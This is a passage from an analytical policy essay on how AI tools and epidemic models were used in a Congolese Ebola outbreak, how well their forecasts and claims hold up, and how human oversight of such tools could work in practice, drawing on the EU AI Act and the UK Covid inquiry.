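| LOVS | Collects published evidence, maps risks and answers questions | Forecast a filovirus event 24 days before Congo's outbreak was confirmed | Its own case study |

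Claude's role is the closest to community evidence. According to Antena 3's *Cum ajută Inteligența Artificială în lupta cu bolile grave*, a Romanian account of a Euronews story, community health workers in Congo go from door to door giving advice, recording recoveries and deaths, and referring people with suspicious symptoms. A report by Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes a project that digitised the workers' notebooks and used the model to analyse them. WHO's Africa office, INRB and the vaccine coalition CEPI took part. Marie Roseline Belizaire, who directs emergency preparedness and response at the Africa office, gave the one-hour figure. She is well placed to know how long reports take, but as a participant she is not an independent evaluator. The figure also measures only speed. Antena 3 adds that the analysis identified possible outbreaks and allowed authorities to send supplies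 early, but judging that claim would require knowing how many of those outbreaks were real.

Etien Luc Koua, who manages health emergency intelligence for WHO in Africa, made the detection claim in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026). It does not describe the start of this epidemic, even if it is right for the region as a whole. Assuming 50 deaths by 24 May, Mooring and colleagues estimated that the first person caught the virus around 19 February, about twelve weeks before the declaration. The estimated date was earlier if more people had died.

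WHO's Africa office launched PDX in March and describes it in *From data to decisions* as an "AI-enabled intelligence system" for early decisions. WHO Foundation's *Why AI Will Speed up the Next Ebola Response* (2026) says that PDX produced the 80 percent signal for Uganda on 15 May and that it "had proved its strength" when laboratories in Uganda confirmed cases. WHO Foundation's *Prepare, Predict, Act* says that AI surveillance let WHO warn Uganda in time to find cases and trace contacts. But Uganda also declared its outbreak on 15 May, so the warning came at most hours earlier, if it came first at all. A single case also cannot show that 80 percent was the right probability. Testing that would require collecting many such signals and checking whether about four in five came true.

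One person built LOVS, the Latent Outbreak Visibility System, using AI coding agents. Apolitical's *LOVS*, a case study on a platform for public servants, says that on 20 April the prototype predicted at least one new laboratory-confirmed filovirus spillover in sub-Saharan Africa within six months. (Filoviruses include Ebola and Marburg.) The prediction came true, but such events are common. CEPI's chief, Richard Hatchett, had said two months earlier, in allAfrica's *Ebola Has Gone From a Global Emergency* (2026), that a filovirus outbreak had occurred somewhere every year since 2010. If outbreaks start at random, the chance of at least one in six months is 39 percent at an average of one a year and 63 percent at two a year. There were at least two in 2025, a Marburg outbreak in Ethiopia and the Congolese Ebola outbreak that CDC's *Protecting Health Workers and Communities from Ebola* describes.

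The forecast also did not specify a country, so nobody could have used it to prepare Ituri. If the CDC's estimate is right, the spillover had already happened before the forecast, and only the laboratory confirmation was still to come.

LOVS deserves credit for publishing its later forecasts with dates, so other people can check them. On 22 June it predicted more than 1,965 confirmed cases and 988 deaths by 19 July. The official counts were 2,423 and 967, so it was right about cases and slightly too high on deaths. The case forecast set only a minimum, so a count of 10,000 would also have met it. The case study also reports that an analysis from 12 June matched most of the priorities in UNICEF's revised plan six weeks later, and says that LOVS "surfaced and informed" them. The match doesn't show that UNICEF took anything from LOVS, because both drew on the same official reports and any Ebola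 plan will include contact tracing and burials. The case study cites no independent evaluation.

Hatchett sounds more cautious about AI in general. He said in *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak* (Akwagyiram, 2026) that researchers were using it to compare the locations of cases with areas of conflict, and were "kind of learning in real time", which seems a fair description of all four tools.

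### The patients missing from the contact lists

Contact tracing depends on people talking to responders. Health workers ask each patient whom they have touched, list those people and check them for 21 days. If someone on the list falls ill, the team can isolate that person quickly. AP reported in August that 60 to 70 percent of new cases were people nobody had been monitoring. According to The Rio Times, Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, put the share at more than 80 percent in November.

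The same article gives a much more reassuring figure from the European Union's disease agency, which said that 81.6 percent of identified contacts were under follow-up. Both figures can be true, because the first is a share of new patients and the second is a share of people already on contact lists. If 100 people fall ill and only 20 were on a list, even perfect follow-up will catch only 20 of them. A minister who sees only the follow-up rate will think contact tracing is going fairly well. According to the joint statement, responders gave safe burials to almost 90 percent of people whose deaths were registered, but that figure excludes any deaths that families hid.

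The gap also appears in where people died. WHO's *Ebola Disease Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026) counted 482 deaths between its notices of 8 and 23 October, of which 307 (64 percent) occurred in communities. These people died before reaching a treatment centre, or on the way to one. The count does not show whether a family refused care or waited two days for an ambulance.

Reports from health workers and residents suggest several reasons. Semafor describes false claims circulating in displacement camps, where hundreds of people may share a toilet, that the epidemic is a hoax. In July, CARE's *Rejection and fatigue* (2026) reported that health workers were facing rejection. AP reported that health workers in August faced strikes, rebel threats and anger from long-traumatised communities. On 29 November, a crowd attacked a health centre in Beni, in North Kivu province, shortly after staff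 from an Ebola treatment centre had visited, and a resident caring for her sister at the health centre saw flames.

Some people may have sound reasons to avoid health facilities. Infokava reports a warning from Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical aid organisation, that facilities without supplies had become new centres of transmission. A mother who keeps a feverish child away from such a clinic may have judged the danger correctly. She might bring the child if the clinic had gloves, disinfectant and a separate room for suspected cases.

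Social Science in Action's *Rapid Synthesis of Social and Behavioural Science learnings on Ebola* (2026), an early brief for this outbreak, recommended that responders start work with communities and rumour tracking immediately, and use trusted intermediaries to hear what indigenous communities needed. World Health Network's *Stopping Ebola in the DRC* goes further, arguing that contact tracing has failed and that community monitoring should become the main way of finding cases. That would suit an epidemic in which most patients are not on contact lists. But alerts are useful only if someone can investigate them, and surveillance teams in the Nizi health zone were already receiving 60 to 70 a day in August. They were working late into the night and falling behind.

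### From a notebook to a situation report

AI could help process this volume of material. According to the joint statement, responders have trained over 17,000 community health workers. If each of them wrote one page a day, an analyst reading a page a minute would get through 480 pages in eight hours, less than 3 percent of the day's total. Without software, most of the notes would go unread, even if officials valued them.

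The information officials get from the software depends on what they ask it to find. Antena 3's example questions are who has fallen ill, whom they had contact with and where they had been. The answers belong in a line list, and getting them faster should help contact tracers, but the examples don't include why a patient avoided care.

Two short, accurate summaries of the same community reports can lead to different responses. In an invented example, a grandmother in one village has a fever but will not go to the treatment centre because her neighbour waited there for two days without food. A father says he will bring his son when the nurse who speaks their language is back. A family refuses a test because the last result took nine days, and nobody would buy from their market stall in the meantime. One summary might record three refusals under "community resistance", a phrase that also appears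 as an explanation for the virus's spread in Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026). Another might say that people want food at the centre, a particular nurse and quicker results. An official who reads the first might ask for a police escort, while one who reads the second would have three jobs the health office could start that week.

A human analyst in a hurry could also write the first summary, but AI increases the scale of the loss. If the software uses the same categories for every district, it will leave a reason that doesn't fit them out of every district's summary. Summaries also tend to favour what many people mention. Two families' reports that a burial team demanded money may be the first sign of a serious problem, but they are easy to miss among hundreds of complaints about ambulances. Akwagyiram also warns that a model may hallucinate,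 or make something up. An invented reason would be harder to spot than an invented case, because no laboratory can test it.

LOVS has two features that could protect the meaning of reports. It cites the source of each answer, so an official can read the original, and it can connect a count with a description. In the case study's example, confirmed cases have stopped rising in a zone, but responders are reported to be unable to get in, so LOVS suggests that the real number of cases is probably higher. This sensibly uses qualitative evidence to correct a misleading number, as the phone call to a neighbourhood chief did in the earlier Congolese epidemic. But LOVS uses only published material, so it includes a villager's complaint only if an organisation has already chosen to publish it.

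The project that used Claude could test, at little expense, how accurately its situation reports convey what people said. Researchers who know the local languages would mark every reason people gave for avoiding care in 200 notebook pages. They would then compare these with the situation report written from the same pages, and count the reasons that appear in both, only in the notes, or only in the report. The project could also give some officials the report and others the original notes, and see whether both groups proposed the same measures.

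The effect on community evidence also depends on how the saved time is used. If a report takes an hour and the epidemiologist spends the rest of the day phoning health workers about what they wrote, community evidence improves a good deal, but it probably doesn't improve if managers ask for seven more reports instead.

### Crowding out or other causes

The public evidence does not show that projections or AI tools displaced community evidence. WHO had called community engagement key by 19 May, more than two weeks before the CDC projections. Mooring and colleagues varied only isolation in their model, but they also recommended community engagement and safe burials. By November, responders had trained 46,000 "community actors" in addition to the health workers, and had delivered nearly a million hot meals to treatment, isolation and transit facilities. Critics expect officials to miss measures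 like feeding patients when no model includes them.

Officials expressed support for communities, but the people who gathered community intelligence received little practical support. Ana Ndroy Kasime, a community health worker in Nizi, told AP that she and her colleagues bought disinfectant with their own money and had no boots. They earned about $50 a month. Staff at the Nizi treatment centre had gone more than three months without pay, so this looks like neglect rather than a preference for data over people.

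Late detection explains much of the epidemic's early size. WHO's head said in June that the disease "had a big head start", according to AP's *Health workers at center of Congo's Ebola outbreak labor with little pay*. With cases doubling every ten days, finding the outbreak a month earlier would have meant about an eighth as many cases to deal with. It is a weaker explanation for what happened later. If responders had only been catching up, they should have been finding more of the contacts by November, and the share of new cases outside the lists had apparently risen. (The August and November shares come from different people and may not be strictly comparable.)

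Insecurity did not fade in the same way. In late November, fighting trapped WHO staff in a hospital maternity ward near Mongbwalu for more than 24 hours, and WHO moved its Ebola team out of the area. Fighting elsewhere in Ituri kept health teams away from some communities. Paying more attention to local reports would not have let contact tracers cross a front line. Distrust and violence are hard to separate, though. If residents of Beni had complained about the treatment centre's visits before the attack, officials' response to the complaint would be good evidence about crowding out, but the attack by itself is not.

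At least some of the shortage was a failure to get money to the people doing the work, rather than a general lack of money. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* finds that initial American funding was already higher than in two earlier outbreaks. Kaseya said in August that money for salaries was available and that the government was responsible for paying them. The government blamed the delay in payment on checking payrolls, after finding unrelated names on them, and on a switch to mobile payments. The needs have also grown, and WHO says the response will cost $1.576 billion over the six months from late November.

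MSF calls Haut-Uélé province "dramatically overlooked". A lack of staff, access or urgency is a more likely explanation than a risk score that rated the province as safe and led officials to ignore reports from it. WHO knew about the province four months before MSF's criticism. At a press briefing on 21 July, its incident manager named Haut-Uélé as an emerging outbreak and said that plans for rapid response teams would extend to it.

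### Records that could settle it

The best source may be a phone-based platform that responders already use, which Koua describes as storing and triaging alerts from every source, including communities. Its logs should show when each alert arrived, what priority it received and when somebody acted on it. Investigators could compare alerts from neighbours with signals from EIOS or PDX. If community alerts waited three days while software signals waited one, even in districts with enough vehicles and no fighting, that would be evidence of crowding out. If both waited three days, the shortage of staff would be the more likely cause of the delay.

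The triage rules matter as much as the waiting times. A team that can investigate only 40 of 70 alerts might be tempted to choose them by predicted risk score. It would then put alerts from low-scoring zones last and miss cases there, which would keep the scores low. Responders could detect this if they logged the score beside each alert and also investigated a few low-priority alerts chosen at random.

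Africa CDC and WHO jointly lead a team that coordinates support for the response. Its agendas and minutes would show whether social researchers spoke at meetings, and whether anyone changed a decision after hearing them. Budgets would show how much went to feedback systems and how much to data platforms. The notebooks, if kept with the AI-assisted reports from the same days, would show whether officials ever received the reasons that residents gave.

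Researchers could use payroll dates to test the effect of paying workers. If workers in some zones got their back pay weeks before workers in others, researchers could check whether the share of new patients already on contact lists rose after the payments. A clear rise would suggest that community information had been available but nobody was paying people to collect it. Nizi would be a good place to start because its teams were overwhelmed in August, and by mid-November the joint statement listed it as under control.

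## Can human oversight bring back what the model leaves out?

Laws and official guidance usually deal with overreliance by requiring human oversight, so that somebody can question a prediction and refuse to act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it, and judges it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. This test is demanding because an official can follow the required procedure and sign off every prediction without preventing any harm.

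### What a person can add

A person can notice that the situation has changed. If soldiers close the road to an isolation centre, the nurses there know that day, but the model's isolation rate stays at 70 percent of patients until somebody changes the input. People can also learn where a system is regularly wrong. *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic* (Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) cites research on child welfare agencies whose risk scores came from administrative records. The staff knew the scores did not match what they meant by a child at risk, and allowed for this in their decisions.

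A person can also make value judgments, such as how much lost schooling is acceptable in return for fewer infections. And a person can be held accountable for the decision, since voters can remove a minister and bereaved families can question one at an inquiry.

Ministers can still avoid that responsibility by pointing to the experts. According to Hallett, ministers used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the 30 British government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Alex Thomas, an expert witness, told her inquiry that decision-makers used the phrase as a "shield" to hide their own part in unpopular decisions.

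### Ben Green's objection

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that most of them rely on people to do things they often can't, such as recognising when an algorithm's advice is wrong. He also argued that the promise of oversight can legitimise a flawed system, because a government can adopt one more easily if it can say that a person checks the results. That person may then take the blame for the system's mistakes.

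The British pandemic response supports his first point to some extent. Patrick Vallance wrote in his notes for 22 July 2020 that the prime minister had struggled with doubling times and "just couldn't get it". Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, told the inquiry that many ministers weren't confident that they could understand technical material. A minister who doesn't understand doubling times can't judge whether a projection is plausible, but could still ask who will look after a patient's children.

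In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. This suggests that oversight is more likely to help where people know more than the model. Residents probably know more about whether their neighbours will accept isolation, but less about how fast cases will grow if they refuse.

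To illustrate Green's second point, suppose a health ministry buys a risk score that underestimates risk in places without clinics. When critics complain, the ministry replies that a district officer reviews every score. The officer has an hour to review 100 scores and sees only the map that the software produced. If she misses an outbreak, the ministry can say that she failed to use her judgement. Gaube and colleagues call this arrangement an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

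Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works, and then submit both claims to public review.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of his diagnosis but think organisations can design better oversight by naming the overseers, training them and giving them enough time and authority. They also divide the work into at least three layers. In an outbreak, a district officer could correct today's score, an epidemiologist could look for patterns in a month of errors, and a compliance officer could order the ministry to retrain the model. This is a good answer to an objection about one hurried reviewer. But it is a framework with worked examples, and they say researchers still need to establish the conditions for effective oversight.

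Defenders of oversight can also reply that public review takes too long in an emergency. Modellers may have only weeks to model a new virus. Governments could avoid some of the delay by agreeing the rules beforehand, including who must see a model's assumptions and who can object to them.

A weak overseer is better than none if the ministry would have used the risk score anyway, but makes things worse if the ministry bought the score only because someone promised to check it. To find out which case is more common, researchers would have to study how governments buy software, because they can't learn this from laboratory experiments on automation bias.

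### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override a result and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

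Article 14 names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. Awareness probably helps only in part. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested training about automation bias in a simulated flying task. The training made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems that the system hadn't flagged. Two-person crews made both kinds of error about as often as people working alone. A warning about automation bias may therefore do little to make overseers check a district where families are hiding their sick if the software raises no alert there.

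Most epidemic models fall outside these rules. Annex III of the Act lists the systems that count as high-risk, including those that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending out police, firefighters or medical aid, or triage emergency patients. It does not list models that inform epidemic policy, such as those used to decide whether to close every school in a country.

Some epidemic tools might still qualify. If a health agency used risk scores to decide which alerts a medical team should answer first, a lawyer could argue that the software was setting priorities for emergency dispatch. But a conventional transmission model might not count as AI, because the Act's definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

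The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), from The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

A government that voluntarily applied Article 14 to its epidemic models would still meet only some of the critics' demands. Most of the powers the article gives overseers concern results the system has already produced. An official could use them to reject a projection about school closures, but she would not learn from them that nobody had modelled childcare.

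### Overrides in 100 districts

An overseer also needs something to check the prediction against. Suppose a model predicts whether cases will rise or fall in each of 100 districts, and is wrong about 20 of them. Community reports contradict the model in 20 districts, and are right in 12 of these and wrong in eight.

| What the overseer does | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
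| Accepts every prediction | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Overrides 10 districts at random | 2 on average | 8 on average | 26 on average |
| Follows the reports wherever they contradict the model | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Sends someone to check the 20 disputed districts | 12 | 0 | 8 |

If the second overseer sees only the model's own map, she cannot tell the 20 wrong predictions from the 80 right ones, however conscientious and experienced she is, and her overrides do more harm than good. The community reports help because they can be right where the model is wrong. A second report based on the same case counts would probably share the model's mistakes.

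The benefit of following these reports depends on how accurate the model is. The reports contradict 60 percent of its wrong predictions and 10 percent of its right ones. If the model were wrong in only ten of the 100 districts, following reports of the same quality would correct six errors and introduce nine, leaving 13. Following them automatically reduces errors only if the model is wrong in more than about 14 districts. Officials therefore need a record of how often each source has been right, which few would have early in an epidemic. They may also reasonably act on a doubtful report if missing an outbreak would do far more harm than a wasted visit.

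Checking the disputed districts works best, assuming the checks are always right, and takes 20 visits instead of 100. If the checks were right only 80 percent of the time, 12 errors would remain, still fewer than with the reports alone.

The last eight errors are in districts where nobody has contradicted the model, perhaps because people there have stopped talking to health workers. Officials could find some of these errors by also visiting a few of those districts at random. Ten such visits would uncover one error on average.

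### An overdose-risk prototype in Pennsylvania

Sivaraman and colleagues studied what local officials notice when they see a model's predictions for their own area. They built a dashboard called Rx RiskMap around a model that estimates people's risk of dying from an overdose. Developers in the same wider research project had trained the model on Pennsylvania's database of controlled-drug prescriptions, with records for more than five million patients. Nobody had yet used the model in practice. The team showed the dashboard to 11 officials from three local health departments and discussed it with them in focus groups.

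The officials were receptive to using predictions but doubted, with good reason, whether the model and its data would keep up with the epidemic in their areas. Prescription opioids were a main cause of overdose deaths when the developers built the model. Since then, a growing share of deaths has involved synthetic opioids, illegal drugs contaminated with fentanyl, and mixtures of stimulants and opioids. These are less likely to appear in prescription records. In a county where doctors prescribe fewer opioids each year while fentanyl spreads, the model could predict a falling risk while deaths rise. An official who reads the coroner's reports might notice the mistake before the developers do.

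The officials also saw the predictions as a way to argue for their priorities to other organisations. This could help a small department that struggles to get attention. It could also tempt an official to use a map she doubts to support a funding request, and more senior readers might then trust the map more than she does.

The study realistically describes why officials might distrust a model, but it doesn't show that they would override the right predictions, because they only discussed a prototype and did not use it to allocate supplies. Sivaraman and colleagues also found that local health departments' workload made it hard to involve them in designing the tool, so the people who know an area best may have little time to check predictions about it.

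### Remedies and the evidence for them

Governments could try several ways to make human oversight more than a formality. Some could correct a wrong prediction, some could add a missing measure, and some could do both.

| Remedy | Could it correct a wrong prediction? | Could it add a missing measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials write down their own judgement first | Yes, if they have other information | Only if they also list measures first |
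| Someone verifies disputed predictions | Yes | Only if the visitor asks why people behave as they do |
| An outside group challenges the advice | Yes | Yes, if its members know of one |
| Local teams may depart from the central plan | Yes, in their own area | Yes, in their own area |
| Officials reply in writing to contrary community reports | Yes | Yes, if a report suggests one |

**Judging first** has direct experimental support. In a 2021 study, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to choose before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. But participants liked them less, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited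 most. The experiment used everyday choices with low stakes. A minister could similarly write three lines about what she expects and which measures she would consider before opening the modellers' slides. If she knows nothing about the outbreak, she will be guessing.

**Verification** looks best in the 100-district example, but people tend to skip it when it takes effort, as they did in the data-labelling experiment. Staff who are told to verify but aren't given a vehicle and a day to use it would probably record the check without doing it. An explanation generated by the software is not a substitute. Sivaraman and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists relied too heavily on misleading explanations when they didn't know the underlying data well.

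**Independent challenge** works better when the challengers believe what they are arguing. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who sincerely held a minority view with people playing devil's advocate, and found that sincere dissent prompted more original thinking. This favours inviting someone who has worked in the villages over asking a civil servant to play devil's advocate.

Sincere dissenters can still be wrong. On 20 September 2020, Boris Johnson held a "challenge" meeting with dissenting scientists and Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell. Over the next few weeks, the government imposed only weak restrictions in England. The meeting may not have caused that decision, but Hallett thinks a short lockdown then could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe. A minister can also choose challengers who will say what he wants to hear, so someone else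 should select them.

The evidence on **local discretion** is mixed. Welsh vets used it during the foot-and-mouth epidemic, as did vets in Cumbria once there were enough of them. Hallett, in *Module 2 Report*, credits Scotland's swift and strict local measures with avoiding a nationwide lockdown in autumn 2020. But she thinks failed local restrictions probably contributed to Wales having the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations from August to December. National governments imposed most of these restrictions on particular places, so they are better evidence about local targeting than about local power. A district that departs from the plan can also spread infection to its neighbours, so the case for discretion is stronger for childcare or ward visits than for lifting travel limits.

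**A recorded reply** would require officials to say what they did about a community report that contradicted the model, and why. The closest experimental evidence comes from another study by Skitka, Mosier and a colleague, published in 2000. Participants who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. No participants had to respond to community reports, so the study supports accountability more than this particular procedure.

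British scientific advisers would have welcomed replies. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural science subgroup, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". If professors with a formal role couldn't find out what happened to their advice, a community health worker has little chance of doing so unless a rule requires officials to reply. Officials could still paste a standard sentence under every complaint, but requiring them to name the measure they considered and the reason they rejected it would make that harder.

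### What the British government accepted

Hallett made 19 recommendations in November 2025. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (March 2026) says the government broadly agrees with them, but its answers on expert advice and the effects of emergency measures vary a good deal.

| Recommendation | Response in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Invite the devolved governments to SAGE from the outset | Done; their chief scientific advisers will attend, initially as observers |
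| Keep a register of experts and refresh it through open calls | The government will improve its existing register in 2026 and explore open calls in the longer term |
| Publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible | Agreed in principle, but the government of the day will weigh the risks |
| Set standard terms and support for advisers | The government will review them by 2027 |
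| Agree a framework for people at risk from a disease or from the response to it | The health department will review existing guidance |
| Make assessments of children's rights a legal requirement | Declined for now |
| Prepare central taskforces to commission and combine advice | Plans drafted, and partly tested in an exercise in autumn 2025 |

The government declined the legal duty on children's rights because it feared a "mechanical recitation of points". That worry is fair and applies equally to recorded replies. But officials who are free to skip an assessment in an emergency are most likely to skip it when their decisions affect children most.

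Hallett's most relevant proposal for the option set is that advisers give decision-makers a "menu of options", though it is not among her 19 recommendations. Woolhouse had told her inquiry that reporting a single consensus gives policymakers "an overly limited set of options". Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, thought a prime minister who heard several opinions would simply ask which scientist to believe. Hallett sided with consensus overall, but wanted the minutes to state how confident the advisers were and what caused their uncertainty.

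The government passed proposals outside the 19 to its policy teams for consideration, so it has not formally committed to the menu. Its closest commitment is in its new pandemic strategy, where it promises to develop a set of community measures that takes account of their unequal effects and to consult people with lived experience. Civil servants could use that work to add measures such as childcare before the next emergency.

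A single taskforce that commissions advice can stop ministers' offices from sending modellers vague or duplicate requests, which was a problem in 2020. But if its staff never think of childcare, advisers may never be asked about it. The Institute for Government notes that the inquiry criticised the previous Covid-19 Taskforce for lacking diverse thinking and being closed to outside voices. Advisers therefore need to be able to raise subjects nobody has asked about, as Scotland's advisory group did eight times during the pandemic.

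Ministers have been less definite about outside challenge. The inquiry's first report recommended red teams, groups that look for weaknesses in plans and advice. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) quotes its recommendation that members come from outside government and the civil service. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* describes ministers as non-committal about external teams. In an implementation update, the UK Government (2025) planned a pilot for autumn 2025 and a wider capability, led by the Government Office for Science, for autumn 2026. Departments would use it case by case to test their risk planning. That could expose a measure missing from a plan, but it would not provide anyone to challenge ministers as they choose between measures during an epidemic.

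### Checking accuracy and checking options

Officials could miss the best response even if a model's predictions were right for all 100 districts. Besides checking the predictions, they need a separate check for measures the model left out, because these omissions don't show up in the records used to find wrong predictions.

To check accuracy, officials need to save each prediction with its date and compare it with what happened. They should also look at errors by place and group, since a good average can hide the fact that the model is usually wrong in one district. *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* (Campbell, 2026) proposes a minimum standard of performance for every group, and points at which experts must review particular results. For a projection, officials can at least check whether its assumptions came true, for example that 70 percent of patients would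 isolate.

To check for missing options, officials would start a list of possible measures before the modellers report. In the invented outbreak, they would ask families who had refused isolation, as well as nurses, what might change people's minds, and add every answer to the list alongside school closure and the curfew. Officials could remove a measure only for a written reason, such as cost or illegality, and its absence from the model would not be an acceptable reason.

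When modellers can't estimate a measure's effect, they could still calculate how well it would have to work to match other measures. Childcare, for example, would match travel restrictions if it got about 28 percent of patients to isolate, and would match school closure at 33 percent.

Somebody also has to decide whose suggestions reach the list. Campbell proposes paid community boards with decision-making authority, drawn from groups that governments have historically marginalised. Such boards would give residents more power than a consultation does, but the article doesn't test its proposals. A board chosen by a village head could miss the same things as a village meeting that he chairs, so organisers would need to recruit some members independently.

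### Testing the checks during an epidemic

Health agencies could test whether human oversight improves accuracy without withholding oversight from any district. Each week they would save the model's prediction for every district, then the community reports, then the overseer's decision. Independent teams would find out whether cases were rising, visiting districts where the model and the overseer agreed as well as those where they disagreed, because both could be wrong. The teams should not know what the model or the overseer had predicted.

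One round of predictions for 100 districts would not be enough to show that the reports do better than chance. In the example, the reports were right in 12 of 20 disputes, and random guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. If the reports' true success rate were 60 percent, researchers would need about 194 disputes to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the reports do better than guessing. At 20 disputes per round, that would take nearly ten rounds, and more if the same disputes recurred in the same districts.

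A test of the options check needs a comparison group. Organisers could randomly choose half the districts to start keeping an open list of measures and replying in writing to contrary reports, while the other half start two months later. Researchers would count how many districts in each group adopted a measure from outside the central plan within the first month. If 20 percent did so under the usual arrangements and 50 percent under the new rules, about 40 districts in each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference.

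The trial would have to track how soon patients sought care and what share of them isolated, as well as how many measures were adopted, since some of those measures will be useless. Tracking these outcomes might require more districts or a longer delay before the second group started. Researchers should also record the hours staff spent on lists and replies. If nurses in the first group spent their afternoons answering complaints while patients waited for an ambulance, the check could lengthen the delays it was supposed to shorten.
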